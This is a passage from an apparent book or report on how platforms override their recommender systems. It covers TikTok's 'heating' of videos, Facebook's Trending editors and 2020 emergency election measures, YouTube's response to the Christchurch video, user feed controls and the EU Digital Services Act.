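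Demoting a category affects good sources as well as bad ones. Under Meta's demotion policy, low-quality news outlets lost the most reactions, but high-quality outlets also lost many. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets. Over the whole period from 2016, low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets, so a feed that promotes posts with more reactions will tend to favour low-quality outlets unless another ranking rule offsets this.

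### TikTok's heating button

Staff can use the same kind of control to promote content. Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed that TikTok employees could make a chosen video popular, a practice known inside the company as heating. They entered a target number of views, and the system made sure the video reached it, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*.

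TikTok said that it promoted some videos to vary what people see and to introduce celebrities and new creators. Forbes's sources said that staff also used heating to attract influencers and brands, who were more willing to work with TikTok when their videos had high view counts. Creators without a relationship with TikTok could lose out, because every guaranteed view takes a place in somebody's feed.

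TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* summarises a Forbes report that employees of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and even contractors had a say in which videos to promote. Some employees broke company policy by promoting their own accounts or those of their spouses and other people they knew, and one video promoted this way received more than 3 million views. TikTok replied that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve promotions there.

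According to the leaked documents, heated videos made up 1–2% of daily views, but TikTok told Forbes that promoted content accounted for about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds, the app's main recommendations. The first figure is a share of views and the second appears to be a share of distinct videos, so both can be true if a heated video gets 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one.

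Suppose 10 million videos appear in feeds on one day and average 1,000 views each. TikTok's percentage then amounts to 200 heated videos. If these receive 1% of the 10 billion views, they average 500,000 each, which is plausible for a tool that lets staff set a target. A user who watches 200 videos a day would see two to four heated ones. If TikTok's percentage referred to views instead, that user would see one heated video every 250 days, and the two accounts would contradict each other. They may also cover different countries or dates.

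In May 2023, TikTok denied heating content related to members of the Biden administration, members of Congress, governors, state attorneys general, or political activists on either side. Its full answer to a congressional committee's question, in *Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (2023), was "No". TikTok gave no log or audit that outsiders could use to check this answer, and the question did not cover brands or foreign politicians.

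The US Justice Department raised heating again in July 2024, while defending the law that threatened to ban TikTok. Government lawyers argued that China could direct ByteDance to manipulate the feed covertly, and cited heating to show that this danger was more than theoretical (Los Angeles Times, *Justice Department says TikTok collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion*, 2024). Heating shows that staff could promote videos by hand, but it is not evidence that anyone had done so for China. The lawyers also wrote in their brief that TikTok did not disclose which posts it had heated (The Washington Times, 2024).

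In court documents from later that year, Kentucky alleges that an internal report noted a high volume of "not attractive subjects" in the main feed, and that TikTok then changed its algorithm to show fewer of them, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. TikTok responded that the documents were outdated and taken out of context, as Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported for NPR. If the allegation is true, the change affected far more people than an employee heating a friend's video would.

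### Facebook's Trending editors

Facebook's Trending list, launched in 2014, displayed popular news topics beside the News Feed. Software proposed the topics, and contract editors approved them, wrote short descriptions and could add or exclude a topic by hand. In May 2016, Gizmodo reported claims by former team members that some editors had suppressed conservative news. Facebook said it had investigated and found no evidence of systematic political bias, but could not rule out isolated cases.

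In August 2016, Facebook dismissed the editors of its Trending list and left more of the work to software. The remaining staff were supposed to check only that each topic reflected a current news event. Within days, the list included a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. The Washington Post then logged the topics displayed to four accounts on working days from 31 August to 22 September, and found five false stories and three seriously inaccurate ones. Without a similar log from the editors' time, these numbers can't show how much less accurate the list had become.

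The false story passed as news because many people were sharing and discussing it. Rejecting it required someone to check whether it was true, which could not be determined from the number of mentions. When Facebook dismissed the editors, it removed a possible source of political bias but also weakened its check on accuracy. Human judgement remained, because engineers decided what made a topic count as trending.

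In January 2017, Facebook began to consider how many publishers were covering a topic when it chose topics for its Trending list. This made it harder for one popular hoax to reach the list. Facebook also stopped personalising the topics. It closed Trending in 2018, when the list supplied less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average.

### Editors who work with a recommender

Other services divide the work between editors and a model. For some themed playlists on the music service Spotify, such as songs to sing in the car, editors assemble a pool of songs that fit the theme, and an algorithm selects the ones it predicts each listener will like.

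Spotify said in 2019 that personalising these playlists had increased the number of artists featured by 30%, and the number of listeners who later sought out a song for themselves by 80%. The first increase is almost a consequence of the design. If a playlist draws each listener's 50 songs from a pool of 200, instead of giving everyone the same 50, it can feature up to four times as many songs, but each song in the pool reaches only a quarter of the audience on average. The second figure is more informative because it measures what listeners did afterwards, but showing that personalisation caused the increase would require a randomised comparison.

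*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) reports a field experiment at a German news website that compared an editor's selections with a recommender's. The recommender could attract more engagement if it had enough data about the reader, but the editor did better when there was little data or when news was breaking. The recommender also reduced the variety of what people read.

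These results support letting editors control urgent stories and the page that new readers see, while the recommender orders other articles for regular readers. They cover only engagement on one website, and a publisher may still pin an important story that gets fewer clicks than the recommender's choice.

### What people judge well and badly

Editors can know things that a model's data shows only later or never, such as that a story is false, that a song doesn't suit a funeral playlist, or that an item looks popular because a fault caused its views. People are most useful when the relevant facts are not in the logs and there are few decisions to make.

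Staff on a large platform cannot individually review most of what it recommends. TikTok told Congress in 2023 that it had more than 150 million US users and more than 5,000 people moderating content for the United States. If each user watched 100 videos a day, that would be about 3 million daily views per moderator. Staff can review the few videos that account for many views, or write rules that apply to the rest.

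Reviewers also disagree with each other. When two experts at Target labelled the same recommendations, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, even though they were judging household products rather than politics. Outside pressure can make decisions even less consistent. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2020 NBC News report that Facebook had relaxed its misinformation rules for conservative pages because it was sensitive to claims of bias.

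Favouritism is harder to detect in a personalised feed than on a printed front page. Everyone who buys a newspaper can see which story its editor put first, but a TikTok user can't tell whether a video appeared because of the model's prediction or because an employee wanted it to succeed. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that people think social media gives everyone the same opportunity to reach an audience, but that platforms can to some degree choose who succeeds.

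### Access, records and expiry dates

Operators can reduce these risks by treating an override like any other change to a live system. The software would refuse it until staff had completed a record such as this one:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Multiply the scores of one account's posts by 0.4 |
| Reason | Two false posts within 90 days |
| People responsible | One employee requests it and another approves it |
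| Expiry | After 14 days, unless someone renews it |
| Notice | A message to the account's owner |
| Expected effect | Views per post fall by about half |

A short list of authorised staff helps only if the software enforces it. TikTok had a policy on heating, its term for manually boosting videos, yet employees reportedly promoted their own accounts. Software can stop people from approving their own requests or changing the ranking of an account registered to them. It won't detect that an account belongs to a spouse or friend, so someone also has to audit the records.

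Requiring a second person to approve manual ranking changes makes both mistakes and favouritism less likely. If each of two people wrongly approves 10% of improper requests and they decide independently, 1% get through. Two colleagues trying to win the same brand as a partner are not independent, so the second approver should come from another team. For an urgent block, one person can act at once and a second can review the decision within hours, because wrongly hiding a video for an afternoon usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous one up.

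The recorded reason should cite a written rule so that auditors can compare how staff treated similar accounts. Auditors could not tell from a free-text note such as "low quality" whether a large publisher had escaped a penalty that small ones received.

Operators could label items that staff promote. Insider Intelligence asked in *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven* (2023) whether labels like those on sponsored posts could identify such videos. Douek said that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating would be a first step. A label can't inform the people who miss a post because it was demoted, but the operator can notify the account's owner. Facebook's notices to groups let administrators contest penalties and let researchers work out when enforcement began, but they also explained how to cancel a strike by deleting the post.

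An operator can measure an override's effect by withholding it from a small random group of users. Suppose an account's posts would normally appear in 1% of feeds and a demotion should reduce this to 0.5%. About 4,700 feeds with the demotion and 4,700 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for prevalence. A large service could collect these within minutes.

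Withholding an override to measure its effect would be wrong if the posts were dangerous. The operator can instead log each post's score before and after the override and calculate where the post would otherwise have appeared. This shows how far the post moved and whether the multiplier worked, but not how users would have responded without the override. The log should also mark views that staff guaranteed, or the next model may be trained on them as if they were evidence of a video's appeal.

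Without expiry dates, overrides accumulate. If staff add 20 a week and never remove any, more than 1,000 will be active after a year, many written for an older model or a forgotten event. If each lasts 14 days, about 40 will be active at a time, few enough for a person to review. With expiry dates, staff must also decide whether to renew temporary crisis settings, which can change what millions of people see and may otherwise stay in place after the crisis ends.

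## Emergency measures in elections and crises

During a disputed election or after a terrorist attack, harmful posts can appear faster than staff can review them one at a time. Some companies therefore prepare emergency settings that change how the recommender treats whole classes of posts. These settings also affect many people who have done nothing wrong, so the company should decide in advance what triggers a setting, who may switch it on, how much harm to ordinary posts is acceptable and when it ends. For example, a video service might plan to halve the score of every clip from an account less than a week old if user reports of violence triple within an hour. The head of safety could switch this setting on alone, knowing from an earlier test that new creators would lose 40% of their views. It would end after 48 hours unless a second manager renewed it.

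### Facebook's break-glass measures

Before the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, Facebook staff prepared temporary changes they called "break the glass" measures. The full list is not public, and most of what outsiders know about the measures comes from leaks. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to Congress and the US financial regulator, and news organisations obtained redacted copies. Jackson (2024) writes in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that there were 63 measures, and that a leaked memo by congressional investigators, which he helped to write, describes 12 of them.

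Some measures limited what people could do, such as comment in certain groups, while others changed what they saw. In proportional demotion, software estimated the probability that a post was hate speech or incitement and reduced its distribution by the same percentage, so a post judged 30% likely to be hate speech lost 30% of its distribution. Facebook also demoted publishers with a low "news ecosystem quality" score, its internal rating of news pages. It stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old because its software could not reliably identify political groups younger than two weeks.

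The dates for seven of the measures that affected recommendations or ranking are:

| Measure | Start | End | Return | Second end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups under 21 days old | 4 October | Kept | | |
| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October | 10 December | None listed | |
| Demote political videos from low-quality news pages | 12 October | Kept | | |
| Demote likely hate speech and incitement proportionally | 20–26 October | 3 December | After the attack of 6 January | 25 January |
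| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for a new false claim | 30 January |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted false content | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
| Demote low-quality news and promote high-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |

Facebook withdrew several measures in steps, for example reducing the news-quality setting to 75%, 50% and 25% before switching it off. Withdrawing a measure gradually gives staff a chance to notice harm returning, but five of the seven measures ended within 11 days of each other, so staff would have struggled to tell which one had mattered.

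Facebook withdrew as many as 22 emergency measures at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet cited in *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*, an Associated Press story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congressional investigators counted at least 34. The lower figure appears to cover only measures that Facebook used again in January, which would explain the difference.

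On 8 December, a Facebook employee reported that an error had switched off three emergency measures early, including a freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hateful and violent speech. The company left them off, reasoning that the change was unlikely to be obvious and that restoring them was not worth the risk.

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's victory, and began entering the building just after 2 pm. Facebook managers approved several additional measures at emergency meetings later that day, including demoting posts that incited violence, as Riley (2021) reported in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*. Facebook took a week or more after the attack to restore its demotions of low-quality news and of users who repeatedly posted false content, although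 the software already existed.

### Why Facebook withdrew them

Haugen said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that Facebook changed the settings back to put growth ahead of safety. Dani Lever, a company spokeswoman, told the Associated Press that Facebook's decisions took into account signals from the platform and information from law enforcement, and that some measures stayed in place well into February. Rosen (2021), Facebook's head of integrity, wrote in his reply, *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, that the company responded to signals such as spikes in reported content and turned some measures off gradually as those signals returned to earlier levels. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one part of its election plan.

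The leaked documents partly support both accounts. By Facebook's own measurements, violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December, as Rosen's explanation implies. But growth was also a concern, and in February 2021 the company's growth team urgently asked for an end to all the emergency limits on groups. That request came too late to explain the December withdrawals, and the clearest evidence that safeguards conflicted with growth relates to groups rather than the demotion of news. Some staff suspected another motive. An employee who left in 2020 wrote that Facebook had withdrawn working safeguards because it feared the reaction of the public and of "policy stakeholders".

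The company's signals measured too little, even if it followed them faithfully. After the election, Trump supporters formed Facebook groups under the slogan "Stop the Steal", claiming that he had won. The first had more than 360,000 members when Facebook removed it on 5 November, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*, an NPR report. Facebook had no rule against falsely claiming that the election was stolen, so such claims counted as violations only if they broke another rule. The measured level of incitement could therefore fall while the movement grew. By the end of November there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43. In a later analysis quoted by Riley, Facebook concluded that it had missed the harm in the wider network because it focused on individual violations.

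An end date tied to the transfer of power would have avoided this problem. Congress was due to certify the result on 6 January and Biden to take office on 20 January. Rosen says that Facebook planned its election strategy to run through the inauguration and kept many of the temporary measures until then, but five of the measures in the table had ended by 10 December. Facebook's leaders also discussed a senator's request to keep the protections until Georgia's runoff election on 5 January, but concluded that a state election did not qualify.

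Facebook did set a date for one later restriction, a ban on adverts for weapon accessories until at least 22 January, two days after the inauguration (Rosen and Bickert, 2021, *Our Preparations Ahead of Inauguration Day*). A date like this works best as a minimum, with staff checking the signals before they let the measure lapse.

Nobody can show whether keeping the measures would have changed what happened at the Capitol, because the false claims also spread on television and other websites, and Facebook had no comparable group of users for whom it had kept every measure in place. Facebook says stricter controls beforehand would not have helped.

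### Emergency ranking during a feed experiment

The emergency measures also complicated a study of Facebook's ordinary ranking. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave a random group of users a feed in reverse chronological order. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the normal feed than of the chronological one. Facebook had changed the normal feed's algorithm during the experiment, but the published paper did not report the emergency measures, so readers could conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

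Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much this mattered in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in *Science*. They used data from Meta on views of news links from more than a thousand sources in the year around the experiment, including only links that people had shared at least 100 times. They counted a source as untrustworthy if the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting mixed or worse. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than at other times. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

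To illustrate how emergency measures could have affected the experiment's result, suppose 10% of the chronological feed was untrustworthy. The normal feed's share, 40.9% smaller, would then be 5.9%. If emergency measures had lowered that share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 7.8% without them (5.9 / 0.76), which is 22% below the chronological feed's share. But the share was lower for only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If people viewed the same amount each day, the normal feed's share would have been 6.8% without the measures, or 32% below the chronological feed's.

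In both cases, the emergency measures explain part of the gap, and the normal ranking still shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. This comparison is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with at least two reports for misinformation. Still, the comparison supports a narrower criticism than University College Dublin's headline, *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024), might suggest.

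The 24% is an uncertain measure of what Facebook's changes did. It comes from a comparison over time, without a group of users who kept the old ranking, and people may read different news while votes are being counted. The news-quality demotion was also off for more than a month in the middle of the period, from 10 December to 13 January, so it can't explain the whole average by itself. The 24% could also be too low, because Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the fall.

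According to Jackson, the researchers stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Because assignment was random, their comparison is still informative about the two feeds as they operated that autumn, but it can't show how the normal feed would have performed without the emergency changes. The editors of *Science* thought readers needed a more prominent warning and published an editorial called "Context matters in social media", according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts a Wall Street Journal report.

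The researchers registered their plan before the experiment, but platforms have no practice of registering changes to their algorithms in advance. If platforms published a dated log of their emergency settings, outsiders could analyse the periods when those settings were active separately from the periods when they were not.

### YouTube after the Christchurch attack

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and filmed the killings with a head-mounted camera. In the hours that followed, people uploaded copies of the video to YouTube as often as once per second, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Independent.

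YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos, and a person decides whether to remove them. As video of the 2019 New Zealand shooting spread, YouTube suspended human review and let the software remove videos on its own (Engadget, *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend*, 2019). Neal Mohan, then chief product officer, said in an NPR interview published by KETR (2019) that the reason was the unprecedented volume. YouTube also temporarily disabled several search functions.

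At one upload per second, 3,600 copies arrive in an hour. If each takes a minute to review, 60 people have to work without a break to keep up, and copies in the queue can gain viewers. Skipping review removes that delay but also the check on mistakes. Mohan put the total removed in the tens of thousands and acknowledged that the software also deleted harmless videos. If 5% of 20,000 removals were wrong, that would be 1,000 legitimate videos. Since YouTube could restore those videos later, acting first and reviewing afterwards was reasonable here, as it is for an urgent manual block.

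The bypass made removal faster but did not make the software better at recognising the video. Many uploaders had altered their copies, and some versions got past the detection system. Disabling search functions partly made up for this by making copies harder to find, but it also limited search for everyone looking for something else.

Facebook's staff mostly overrode the normal ranking by adding rules, whereas YouTube's staff gave automation more authority than usual. Facebook combined the two approaches during the 2020 election, when, according to Rosen, it also removed some posts before review at a lower level of confidence than usual. YouTube's measure had a simpler trigger than Facebook's, because the review queue was growing faster than people could handle. Such a measure can end when the queue is manageable again, and reviewers can then check the automatic removals for mistakes.

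### Whether emergency measures should become permanent

If an emergency measure reduces harm during an election, a company needs a reason to end it afterwards. Facebook kept some of its measures, including one from October 2020, when it stopped recommending political groups. It later made that change permanent. Before the change, 14.6% of the political group recommendations it displayed were for groups it later removed for breaking the rules, compared with 0.8% for other groups. That is a strong case for a restriction, but about 85% of the political recommendations were for groups that Facebook did not remove, and these groups lost a way to find members.

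Facebook staff disagreed with the company's leaders about limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people through a chain of shares. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist estimated that a limit would reduce political misinformation in links by 25% and in photos by half. Some members of the integrity team wanted to make the limit permanent. According to Michigan Public, company spokesman Andy Stone told NPR that Facebook uses the measure sparingly because it reduces harmless and harmful posts equally. The published estimate doesn't settle this because it covers only misinformation and not other posts.

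Harmful posts are hard to recognise, so catching more of them usually means wrongly flagging more of the others. In 2020, a Facebook employee wrote that when the company required 95% of automatic actions against hate speech to be correct, its software caught about 1% of hate speech. If it had caught 10%, fewer than 25% of its actions would have been correct. Out of 10,000 hateful posts, the stricter setting would catch about 100 and wrongly flag about 5 other posts. The looser setting would catch 1,000 and wrongly flag more than 3,000.

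Deleting 3,000 harmless posts to catch 1,000 hateful ones would be hard to defend. The best argument for proportional demotion is that slightly demoting all of them harms each author much less. As a permanent rule, however, it would do that harm every day, perhaps mostly to people who write about violence or quote abuse to condemn it. Mark Zuckerberg first limited the strength of these demotions because he was concerned about engagement, then allowed full strength only in emergencies.

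Evidence on individual measures is thin, and some of it is easy to misread. According to one internal chart, demoting repeat offenders reduced views of misinformation in groups by roughly 42%, particularly in political groups. But according to the accompanying note, misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat. If both statements describe the same groups, total views must also have fallen by roughly 42%. Either the demotion reduced harmless views by the same proportion, or people were using the groups less for some other reason.

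Facebook limited each group member to inviting 100 people a day, and later 30. An internal assessment found that lower limits reduced accepted invitations by 16–29% and the number of groups active each day by 1–2%, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes staff cared about most. However, the limit had restrained 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group on 4 November, so the average over all groups may have hidden a benefit in the few that mattered. Michigan Public says Facebook kept the limit, while the congressional investigators say it ended on 16 December.

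Preparing emergency measures in advance is not enough if people have to switch them on after the harm is visible. The first Stop the Steal group gained its 360,000 members in less than a day. A permanent rule that triggers automatically could be a better compromise, such as a low invitation limit that applies only to groups growing faster than a set rate. Most groups would never grow that fast, and staff could lift the limit after checking that a group had grown for harmless reasons.

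Newer experiments provide some evidence from outside the companies. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved them up or down. This changed participants' feelings towards political opponents. The result supports the idea that ranking can affect hostility, but a ten-day experiment can't show what a permanent change would do. One researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain called for longer studies on more platforms and in more countries.

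Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on a whole society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials rest on assumptions that can easily fail on social media. If Facebook limits resharing for one user in a hundred, a false post still spreads through the other 99. If it limits resharing for everyone, the post may never become popular. A small trial could therefore underestimate the effect of an emergency measure.

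Companies could learn more about a measure by withdrawing it in stages. Facebook could have kept its measure for another month in a randomly chosen half of the country's regions and compared both harmful and ordinary posts between the two halves. Assigning whole regions would capture some of the spread of posts between users. The usual objection to withholding protection for an experiment is much weaker once the company has decided to remove it for everyone.

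## Control by users and requirements in law

Users can also overrule a recommender, but only for their own account. Someone who keeps seeing diet videos can press "not interested", block the channel, clear the viewing history or switch to a feed without personal ranking. These controls act on different parts of the system, and some work much better than others.

### What each control changes

Companies rarely publish exactly how their controls work. In a recommender built in stages, they would normally have these effects:

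| Control | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | The item disappears and the model gets one negative response | The reasons for proposing similar items |
| Block a source | A rule removes everything from that account or channel | Copies and similar items from other accounts |
| Clear the history | Features based on past behaviour go blank | Followed accounts, country, device |
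| Reset recommendations | The system treats the user as new | The user's habits, from which it learns again |
| Choose topics | Items with a certain label score higher or lower | Items that the software has labelled wrongly |
| Chronological feed | Posting time replaces the score | The accounts the user follows |
| Unpersonalised feed | The ranking ignores data about the user | The advantage of popular items |

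Blocking a channel sets a rule, so staff can test whether anything from that channel still appears. Pressing "not interested" only adds evidence, which the model's other data can outweigh. Removing one video from the history likewise only changes the evidence. If 20 of the 200 videos a user has watched are about cookery, deleting one of them lowers cookery's share of the history from 10% to 9.5%, which will hardly affect a model that relies on that share.

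According to YouTube's help page, as quoted by Fortune (2022), users can remove single videos from their watch history, pause the history or clear it. Pausing keeps new videos out, but the old ones can still influence recommendations. Clearing the history has a larger effect, but it leaves the user with the poorer recommendations that new users get. The effect may not last, because if diet videos, for example, hold the user's attention as well as before, the feedback loop can bring them back.

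### Mozilla's test of YouTube's controls

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested four of YouTube's controls on real accounts. Its study, *Does This Button Work?*, draws on data from 22,722 volunteers and a survey of 2,757 participants. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to video thumbnails. According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, a news article about the study, pressing the button sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback or, in a control group, nothing. Because everyone pressed the same button, the comparison isn't affected by which kinds of people prefer which control.

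The volunteers shared 567,880,195 recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). That is about 25,000 per volunteer, far too many to compare by hand. Mozilla and researchers from the University of Exeter therefore built a model that judged how similar two videos were, and used it to study whether videos like the rejected one kept appearing. Engadget gives the results:

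| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 88 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 89 |

Blocking a channel worked best, as one would expect of a rule. Even if each further dislike removed another 12% of the remaining unwanted recommendations, a user would need six dislikes to remove more than half.

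Mozilla's companion page, *Does this button work?*, follows one user who removed a video, illustrated with an X-ray of broken bones, about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. The next video in the timeline has a title that begins "A Dad Ate 25". Some participants took further steps, such as watching while logged out or through a VPN, which hides the user's location.

YouTube rejected the criticism, saying the method didn't account for how its controls work. The objection has some merit. "Don't recommend channel" is meant to block one channel, but Mozilla's measure also counted similar videos from other channels. Someone who dislikes one cookery video may want to see others. But the volunteers had pressed a button marked "Stop Recommending", and YouTube kept recommending most of what they were trying to stop.

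Errors in the similarity model could also make the controls look weaker than they were. If a quarter of the supposedly similar videos were unrelated to the rejected one, and no control affected them, a true reduction of 57% would appear as 43%. Such errors would lower all four figures, so the order of the controls is more reliable than the exact percentages. The volunteers had also chosen to install a tool called RegretsReporter, and may have had more complaints than most viewers.

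In June 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University reported that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard for them to find (cited in Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). Their report also criticised how easily users could dismiss time reminders. Meta replied that the reminders worked as intended because they left the decision to the young person, and that parents could set strict limits. Many of these tools do not control recommendations, so the percentage can't be compared with Mozilla's. However, it suggests that users may struggle to find controls on an ordinary page, which Mozilla's experiment could not measure because the extension put its button in plain view.

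### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

A chronological feed is the most drastic control in common use. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports further results of the 2020 election experiment mentioned earlier, which covered consenting users of Instagram as well as Facebook.

People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the apps and were less active there. Guess and colleagues also found that these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both apps. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. The 40.9% gap on Facebook mentioned earlier means that untrustworthy sources' share of the chronological feed was 69% higher than their share of the normal one (1 / 0.591 = 1.69). A user would have had to view 41%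 fewer posts to avoid seeing more untrustworthy ones than before. Facebook's emergency settings account for part of this gap.

The way demotion works may explain some of the rest. Demotion lowers a post's score, but a feed sorted by time doesn't use scores, so a post the company meant to demote appears in its normal place unless the company blocks it.

Sorting by time also favours accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, of which 45 post once a day and five post 20 times a day. The feed then contains 145 posts a day, and 100 of them (69%) come from the five busiest accounts. A publisher can gain views by posting more. A chronological feed is therefore a different ranking rather than a neutral baseline.

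The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, reports that the change did not measurably affect political attitudes. This is good evidence that three months of a chronological feed does little to the average user's opinions, but weaker evidence about ranking in general, because the feed changed several things at once. More political content and less incivility could have had opposite effects on how people felt about their political opponents. Piccardi and colleagues, who moved only hostile and antidemocratic posts, changed those feelings within ten days. The friends and publishers that participants followed also still wrote mostly for people with ranked feeds.

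People may still have good reasons to choose a chronological feed. They can tell why a post is at the top, and those who want to spend less time on an app may see the fall in use as a benefit.

### The Digital Services Act

European law gives users a right to some of these controls. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers online platforms, services that store users' material and show it to the public. Its strictest rules apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union.

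| Article | Applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Explain how the recommender orders items, and let users switch between the available options |
| 34 | Very large services | Assess risks at least once a year |
| 35 | Very large services | Reduce those risks |
| 36 | Very large services | Act in a crisis if the European Commission requires it |
| 38 | Very large services | Offer a version of each recommender without profiling |

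Under Article 27, a company has to state the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. In the earlier three-post feed, the company would have to explain that it values comments above likes and why, but it would not have to disclose the weights of 10 and 1. If users have several ways to order a feed, they must be able to switch between them at any time, and the control for doing so must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the service where the feed is ordered.

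Article 38 requires at least one of the options to work without profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed meets this requirement, and a list of the most popular videos in a country could too.

The articles on risk are less specific about particular features. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the yearly assessment under Article 34 must consider the design of recommender systems. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. A company must also assess these risks before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, and lists testing and adapting the recommender as an example. The company first decides how much testing is enough, followed by auditors, the Commission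 and the courts.

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers extraordinary events that seriously threaten public security or health in a significant part of the Union. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require a very large service to assess whether it is contributing to the threat, take measures and report on them. The company chooses the measures, which can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. Facebook had no such outside deadline when it decided how long to keep its emergency settings after the 2020 election. However, the procedure is too slow for the first hours after an attack like the one in Christchurch.

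Many recommenders in consumer products fall outside these rules. A streaming service that shows only films it has licensed does not publish material on its users' behalf, so it is generally not an online platform in this sense. The same is true of a shop that sells only its own goods, but a marketplace for outside sellers is covered.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch case was the first court test of the right to choose a feed. In April 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook and Instagram did not let people keep a feed without profiling, according to *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025). Users could select a chronological feed, but the app switched back to the profiled one after they closed it. Bits of Freedom then sued in Amsterdam, using an urgent procedure because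 a national election was due on 29 October.

On 2 October 2025, the court decided that Meta had broken the law. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* sets out its findings for each screen:

| Screen | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Failed: the option was two menus away | Passed on iPhone and the web, failed on Android |
| Comments | Passed | Passed |
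| Reels | Failed: no option without profiling | Failed: the switch was hidden |

The judge also considered the automatic return to profiling a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users or wears them down. Meta's defence would have held only if moving to another part of the app counted as a decision to switch back. The court answered that making users choose "again and again" leads to choice fatigue, as quoted in *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). Someone who opens an app ten times a day would have to make the same choice 3,650 times a year.

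The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find for Dutch users, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. It refused to order labels marking a feed as profiled.

Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that they should apply only until the election. Fabbri takes this combination as a sign that the company did not intend to comply. Meta's technical argument was partly sound, however. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) recorded that the changes affected the core of both apps and needed privacy checks, tests and approval from Apple and Google. The court thought a quicker, temporary solution would save little time and carry greater risks, and it suspended the order until 31 December.

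At the hearing in late October, Meta had said it expected to finish the changes by 31 January 2026. It introduced them on 6 January, 96 days after the first ruling, but about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because of bugs and other faults.

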